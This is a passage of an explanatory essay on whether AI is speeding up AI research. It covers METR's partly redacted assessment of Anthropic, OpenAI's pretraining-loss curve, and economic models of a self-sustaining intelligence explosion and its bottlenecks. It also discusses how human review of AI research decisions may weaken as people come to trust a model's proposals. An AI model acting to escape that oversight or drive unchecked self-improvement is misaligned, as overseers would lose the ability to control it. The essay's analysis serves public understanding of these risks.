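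Several of the failures in the shadow evaluations also look fixable. Ignoring a page limit or leaving money unspent shows a lack of discipline more than poor research judgment. Rejecting an ambitious idea after one small experiment is a deeper problem, and it didn't help when Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to spend more time exploring.

Research taste looks more like a skill that models are slowly learning than one that only people will ever have. Models have improved on both of the measures that cover more than one generation, Anthropic's next-step test and METR's test-design task, but they have not caught up with a good researcher on either. Nobody has yet shown that the improvement extends to choosing a long research programme, so it would be unwise to predict when models will match good researchers' taste.

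How much of the work models can take over also depends on how much research taste the work requires. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. If most of it consists of improving known scores, models could take over most of the work while remaining poor at open-ended research.

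People could also keep the authority to decide after models become better at deciding. OpenAI's staff choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and the company could keep it that way. But in practice, people may come to review a model's proposals less carefully. A manager who has approved a model's last 200 proposals, all successful, will probably not spend long on the next one. GovAI recommends that governments require companies to report whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, which would help outsiders notice if human review were weakening.

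## Whether AI progress has sped up because of AI

A laboratory can hand much of its work to models without producing better models any sooner, because something else may be limiting its progress. Researchers therefore have to measure the progress itself, compare it with an earlier period, and work out how much of the difference AI caused. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The evidence that progress sped up is fairly good, but the evidence for the cause is weaker, partly because Anthropic has kept most of that evidence private.

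### Why faster staff may not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, four writing code and six waiting for training runs and interpreting the results. If a model makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes six and a half weeks, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. The extra projects that staff can now fit in may also be worth less than the old ones, because a sensible laboratory tries its best ideas first.

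People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Those tools date from early 2025, and METR had difficulty repeating the trial with newer ones because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. In the results METR published in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took about 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The missing tasks were probably the ones where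 AI helped most, so the true saving was probably larger.

Surveys avoid this problem but have the other one. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high.

Anthropic's count of merged code, which had risen eightfold, doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

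A common model of this kind, called Cobb-Douglas, raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results together. If code is raised to the power of one third and the other inputs stay fixed, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of eight is two. With a power of one fifth, the same increase in code multiplies output by about 1.5.

Kwa also assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. This is the weakest part of the argument, because people write more low-value code when coding takes less effort. Passing tests doesn't guarantee quality either. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed a benchmark's tests. Anthropic counts only code that it merged, which excludes the worst code, but merged code can still be long-winded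 or unimportant.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment looks at the models instead of the staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

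Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team had scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. The team also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, if the public ever does.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which fits a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model so that the gap between the two predicts the results as well as possible. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds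 of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who replotted METR's chart puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

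The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. Changing this and other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies.

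An acceleration factor of 1.1 would hardly be worth reporting, so the published scores alone don't establish that progress has doubled. Most of the METR team still estimated a factor of about two for well-specified tasks because they had other evidence, but they said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's team found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

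There are some reasons to trust it. METR kept control of its conclusions, published a table of what it could not discuss, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. However, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

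### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI's help alone would have brought it to about 1.7 times (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and AI became the main cause later.

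Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI has contributed to faster progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much."

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the change, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The remaining alternatives are new training methods, extra staff, and the possibility that the scores exaggerate the change.

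#### A jump or a faster trend

A new method can give a laboratory a one-time gain without changing its rate of progress afterwards. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit this pattern, with one jump when Claude Mythos appeared and the same rate of progress before and after. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in the first Mythos model to human research, not AI assistance.

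The unreleased models make a single jump much less likely, because their scores keep climbing faster than the old trend. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. But progress could have both jumped and sped up. In dprkay's replotted chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. If the jump came from human work, AI's effect on the trend is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

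#### A late start on reasoning models

AI progress had also sped up earlier, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

A response to METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments by the blogger nostalgebraist, builds on this. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's models improved no faster that year than before. The rate at which Anthropic's scores improved then roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI had sped up the whole field a second time, the frontier should now be advancing at four times its original rate, but each company has doubled its pace only once. Anthropic may have reached large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

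This is a strong objection to treating the published scores as evidence that AI has helped. METR already accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since then. A lasting faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after 2024, without much help from agents. METR's reasons for thinking AI is mostly responsible must therefore be largely in the redacted evidence. Those reasons may be good, but the public evidence isn't enough to choose between the two accounts with much confidence.

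#### Tests that suit the training

Benchmarks consist mostly of gradable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning, so scores can rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress before and after the 2024 change and found that progress had sped up on all but one, a programming test called WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

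METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete for its own staff has grown more slowly, which also suggests that benchmark trends don't fully carry over to real work. However, Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, which could hide progress.

#### Adding companies together

Growth in a total can accelerate even when none of its parts speeds up, because the faster-growing parts become a larger share of it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew at 3 to 4 times a year throughout, and Anthropic's at about 10 times a year.

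Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and multiplies it by 3.5 each year, while another starts with 10 and multiplies it by 10. Their combined revenue grows by a factor of 4.1 in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third, only because the faster company becomes a larger share of the total. Improvement in the industry's best score can similarly speed up when a faster company takes the lead. METR's main estimate avoids this by following one company.

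### Anthropic's factor of two

The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for forecasts. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
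2. AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company had considered the danger of fully automated research but overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before research was fully automated. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no." It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report.

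In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

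METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

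The choice of baseline could determine the conclusion. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The policy requires comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year instead of 15, the threshold would be 36, and the recent 29 would be 1.6 times the baseline.

The second condition is much easier to meet, because it requires only that AI be a plausible cause. METR's evidence satisfies it even if nostalgebraist is right. On the first condition, a company with a central estimate of 1.9 and an interval that reaches 2.8 cannot show that it is below two. A threshold meant to give early warning should count as crossed in that case, since waiting for certainty would defeat its purpose.

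### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. If they supplied half of the earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast, and if they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
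2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas model where the two matter equally, each has a power of one half. With no extra computing power, algorithms improve three times as fast only if there is nine times as much labour. The range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so merely keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour.
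4. After several months of this, the necessary increase might be about tenfold.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Anthropic staff reported a similar speedup in an informal poll, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

The match is weaker support than it looks. Staff voted in the poll by adding emoji to a Slack message, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and the 2025 trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The second step also depends on the power assumed for labour, which nobody has measured well. A threefold improvement would take only about 5 times as much labour if the power were two thirds instead of one half, but 27 times as much if it were one third.

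The argument also assumes that AI caused the doubling. Someone who doubts that AI could have made researchers ten times as productive can use the same reasoning to conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The large gap between that forecast and METR's estimate is a reason both to take the estimate seriously and to want to see the evidence.

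### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is another way to express the loss. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

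OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead, because each further drop in loss takes more computing power than the last.

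The factor of seven is so large partly because the old rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't capture. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sevenfold speedup in the loss trend is therefore compatible with a much smaller speedup in AI progress.

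The speedup may also have little to do with AI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply what its staff had learned in the meantime and use computing power that had been sitting idle. The user doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be shown to be better.

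This explanation fits the data well, since a backlog would produce both the flat years and the sudden drop. If it is right, the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a growing contribution from AI would keep it falling fast. We can only tell which is right from the next few models. If OpenAI published how much computing power each of the 13 models took, outsiders could subtract the improvement due to computing power.

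Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into fragments, which can affect the loss. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

OpenAI's loss departs from its trend, but two capability indexes, ECI and MCI, do not. METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A better base model might then gain less from thinking for longer, so its final score would rise less than expected from its loss. METR presents this only as a hypothesis.

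Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns against relying on it alone to limit AI development, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. For the same reason, loss alone should not be relied on to measure acceleration.

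### Counting discoveries

Another approach is to count what people and models discover. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether they have come faster since language models arrived. These records have an advantage over benchmark scores because proving a new theorem or finding an unknown software flaw is useful in itself, and no laboratory can train a model on the answer beforehand.

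Most discoveries don't feed back into AI. The hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October show that its models can do original work, but not that AI progress has sped up. New algorithms are more relevant, especially those for training neural networks. METR has separated the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. A contest like this records each improvement and who made it, which is close to the evidence needed, though the model is far smaller than those the laboratories build.

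Counts of discoveries can overstate progress. People may search a field more once models make searching easier, and the number of discoveries then rises even if each hour of work is no more productive. Counts can also understate progress, because an important discovery may count no more than a trivial one.

### What a single doubling can show

If METR is right, Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it used to, mainly because of AI. Laboratories, governments and the public would then have half as long to prepare for each new level of ability, even if progress never sped up again.

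A compounding loop requires the pace to keep rising, and METR's method can't detect that because it fits one line before October 2025 and one after, which can show only a single change of speed. If a laboratory gaining 29 points a year had received a one-time boost from AI, it would gain another 29 next year. If its pace rose again by the same ratio, it would gain about 55. The two lines fitted so far would be the same in either case.

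METR's judgement that AI now accounts for 80% of the extra speed is more suggestive than the doubling itself. Suppose that AI's share was 20% in late 2025 and that the total extra speed has stayed at 0.9. AI's part would have grown from 0.18 to 0.72 while everything else shrank from 0.72 to 0.18. The overall trend would look straight, although AI's contribution had quadrupled in a year. The other factors could then fall by only another 0.18, so further growth in AI's part would soon raise the overall pace.

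But the same growth might only be making up for ideas getting harder to find, as in Cotra's third step, leaving the pace unchanged. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how AI's share has changed from one model to the next, and how much more work each improvement now takes. METR saw some of the relevant evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish them.

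## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

Outsiders can't see how AI's share of the work has changed from one model to the next, so economists have estimated the strength of the feedback loop from public information. Their estimates range from probably strong enough to sustain itself to five or ten times too weak. They differ partly because some describe what would happen once AI can do all AI research, while others describe the loop now, when people still do much of the work. A loop that is too weak today could therefore become strong enough in two years.

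### What a doubling of research buys

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a strong feedback loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They imagine AI systems that can do all of AI development, from choosing questions to testing the finished model, while the supply of chips stays fixed and only the software improves.

Soon after such systems exist, a laboratory could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. That would make progress much faster, but the speed might then stay constant. To find out whether it would keep rising, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, has grown.

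Suppose software efficiency has doubled every year, while the number of researchers has doubled every 18 months. Each doubling of researchers has then produced one and a half doublings of efficiency. Once AI does the research, those gains allow one and a half doublings of the workforce, and the loop speeds up. If the number of researchers had instead doubled every eight months, each doubling would have produced only two thirds of a doubling of efficiency, and the gains would fade. Eth and Davidson find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. They conclude that automated researchers could produce far better AI within months.

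The weak point is the measure of effort. Laboratories were buying chips as well as hiring, and if the chips account for part of the progress, adding researchers without adding chips will achieve less than past results imply. Cunningham and colleagues count both researchers and chips as effort. They assume that effort, like algorithmic efficiency, has tripled every year, so each doubling of effort produces exactly one doubling of efficiency, which puts the feedback on the boundary between fading and accelerating.

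Other estimates of algorithmic progress fall on both sides of the threshold. A doubling of effort would have produced 2.1 doublings of efficiency if efficiency had grown tenfold a year, as one estimate has it, but 0.8 if it had grown 2.5-fold. The historical record therefore doesn't settle whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

### The 13% threshold

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to the rest of the economy. In its model, better AI speeds up research on software, chips and other technologies, and advances in one field help the others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

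Whether the feedback sustains itself depends on labour's share of the economy, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each technology, and how many tasks AI can do in each sector. Using past studies of innovation, Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would need to take over only 13% of tasks in every sector to bring on an explosion. Automating 8% would double long-run growth. Chip research matters most, because its returns have historically diminished much more slowly than those of other research. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods.

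The 13% threshold applies to every sector at once, including farms and hospitals, so it is not comparable to the 26% of Anthropic's AI research that the company had handed over to AI by August.

The threshold is so low partly because the model uses the Cobb-Douglas form, in which more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does 13% of the tasks in a process and becomes able to do a thousand times as much of that work. If every task has equal weight, output rises by a factor of 1,000 to the power 0.13, or about 2.5. With a million times as much work, output rises sixfold, and it has no upper limit.

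Suppose the tasks must be done in sequence and each takes the same time. Even if the automated 13% became instantaneous, the whole process would be only 1.15 times as fast, however many AI workers there were. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that such "weak links" would restrain the explosion, because each further increase in AI labour would add less to output as that labour became abundant.

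Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that AI can keep taking over new tasks. In the second example, the maximum speed-up is 1.15 times when AI does 13% of the work, 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, so sufficiently fast automation can offset the drag. This is a good reply, but it makes the outcome depend on how quickly AI masters the tasks it currently finds hardest, which the 13% figure does not measure.

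An explosion could also take many decades if the feedback is only just above the threshold. One simulation reaches a singularity within six years, assuming AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, but it leaves out the bottlenecks.

### If experiments need chips

Computing power is the most likely bottleneck in AI research. A million automated researchers could have excellent ideas and still wait for chips to test them on. How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or choosing better ones.

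Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how much a firm changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They tried two versions of their model and got opposite answers.

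For example, a laboratory might spend $50 million on researchers and $50 million on compute for experiments. A year later, wages are the same, the price of compute has halved, and the laboratory spends $50 million on researchers and $100 million on compute. It now has four times as much compute per researcher.

In the first version of the model, the input is raw compute. The price of compute relative to wages has halved, and the laboratory has quadrupled the compute it uses per researcher. Four is two squared, so the elasticity of substitution is 2. The laboratory has shifted heavily towards compute as it became relatively cheaper, as it would if compute and researchers were substitutes.

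The second version counts experiments close to the size of a frontier model. Suppose the newest model takes four times as much compute to train as the last one. An experiment on that scale then costs twice as much as before, even at the lower price of compute, and the laboratory can afford the same number as last year. The number per researcher hasn't changed despite the higher price, so the elasticity is 0. This means the laboratory is paying more because it can't do without the experiments.

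With the real data, the first version gave an elasticity of 2.58 and the second gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The two answers imply very different gains from automated research. Suppose the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays fixed, and the two inputs start with equal weight. With an elasticity of 2.58, effective research effort rises about 35-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and with zero it doesn't rise at all.

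If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advanced. If they did, a constant staff of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute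 in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The error matters if the ratio changed over the years, which is likely in such a young industry.

The second version still seems closer to how AI research works, because ideas that succeed in small models sometimes fail in large ones. Adding the size of the training runs to the calculation also changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct.

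Laboratories could get around the shortage by making better use of small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's size reliably predicts the full-sized result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-sized test. A fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion, so automated researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. Eth and Davidson also expect more efficient algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also make frontier training more efficient, which leaves the number of frontier-sized experiments unchanged. They therefore disagree about whether tests must keep growing with the largest models.

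The supply of chips could also limit how much a good algorithm helps. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements worked best in very large training runs. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. With 10 units of each, capability is 100, and raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 doesn't change that until the laboratory gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their runs kept getting larger. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

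### If training needs data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a data shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a more sceptical camp that expects data and other problems to slow the process significantly.

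The effect of the missing data depends on which abilities need it. The loop requires only the abilities that help with AI research, many of which involve code and results that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI research speeds up while most of the economy does not. A lack of data about nursing wouldn't prevent this acceleration, but it would keep the resulting machine well short of Good's definition, at least until the faster research produced a better way to learn from a few examples.

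### The least certain link

To apply their condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of three links:

1. How much extra algorithmic efficiency comes from extra research effort.
2. How much extra research effort comes from more capable models.
3. How much more capable models become when algorithms are more efficient.

The first link has a strength of about 1, based on the growth rates already described. The third is estimated at about 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain an acceleration, the second link must then be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or roughly 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to raise Anthropic's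 research productivity by about 15%.

This second link is the least certain because hardly anyone has directly measured how much better research gets when models become more capable. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed no gain at the start of that range and a fourfold gain at the end, the figure Anthropic's staff had reported for Mythos Preview. That works out to about 9% a point, well short of 15%.

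Even 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overstate their gains and research needs chips as well as labour. On these figures, the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

The paper still doesn't rule out a rapid acceleration, because the average may hide a steep rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for AI research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR list several things that could keep an acceleration from lasting, including shortages of data or chips and AI that is good at improving only some kinds of algorithm. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a rapid acceleration that lasts.

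### Naam's case, before and after November

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, gives the lowest estimate of the loop's strength. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects progress to be very fast by the standards of other technologies. But he thinks each advance takes more resources than the last, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace.

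The table shows what different beliefs about research productivity imply in that model. It spreads each possible rise over the same 16 points and compares the result with the 15% threshold.

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | about 7 times |
| 2 times | 4% | about 3.5 times |
| 3 times | 7% | a little over 2 times |
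| 4 times | 9% | about 1.7 times |

A shortfall of 5 to 10 times is consistent with a rise of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times. That was a defensible belief in September, since the gains in METR's May survey were modest.

Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. Two months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic made that claim hard to maintain, at least for well-specified tasks at one company. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reads the report the same way and adds that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns. However, METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

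Cotra calculated from METR's result that AI was making algorithms improve two to three times as fast. If that took two to three times as much effective research, the middle rows of the table apply, and the loop would have to be roughly 2 to 3.5 times stronger to sustain itself. The November data therefore make Naam's gap considerably smaller but do not close it. The loop may be weaker than this estimate because models newer than Opus 4.8 contributed to the speed-up, so the gain may have taken more than 16 points.

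The timing of the gain could matter more. If research productivity tripled and the whole rise came in the last 8 points, each of those points would have raised it by about 15%, and the loop would now be right at the threshold. This possibility is worth taking seriously because METR believes AI became the main cause of the acceleration only recently. OpenAI's loss record is weaker evidence for it, since a backlog of human research may explain that record.

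So Naam's conclusion that the loop falls short may still be correct, but "5 to 10 times" now looks too pessimistic. He wrote that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, remains agnostic about an explosion and expects AI to surpass people in most respects soon either way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he questions whether the safety debate should centre on such an event.

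### Friction

Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a rapid takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argued that too much of each improvement is lost before it can contribute to the next.

Lambert's first reason is that agents are good at improving one number at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a very different skill. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the training that follows pretraining, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but that software never changed his job.

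His second reason is that adding agents helps less and less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Agents could do the planning too, but Lambert expects the same diminishing returns, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Philip Trammell of Epoch AI, whose July report Burtsev cites, likewise argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research.

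His third reason is that people will keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips. He thinks this friction is smaller but permanent.

Lambert therefore expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. The pace at Anthropic doubled within eight months of his essay, which is some evidence against a straight line. But friction can prevent an explosion without preventing all acceleration. If each round passes on only part of its gains, progress can speed up for a while and then settle at a higher rate.

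The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related argument, using software companies as his example. Many now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, and they would remain the bottleneck.

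Narayanan considers this bottleneck good because it keeps people in control. A company could therefore choose to keep it even if AI became able to do the remaining work, but a company in a race might remove it too early. A bottleneck that people can choose to remove is a less reliable limit than one that comes from the difficulty of the research.

### How short each round can get

Even in a strong feedback loop, each cycle would take time. Eth and Davidson name the months needed to train each new generation as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion, along with the limited number of experiments. They respond that better algorithms could shorten the training runs.

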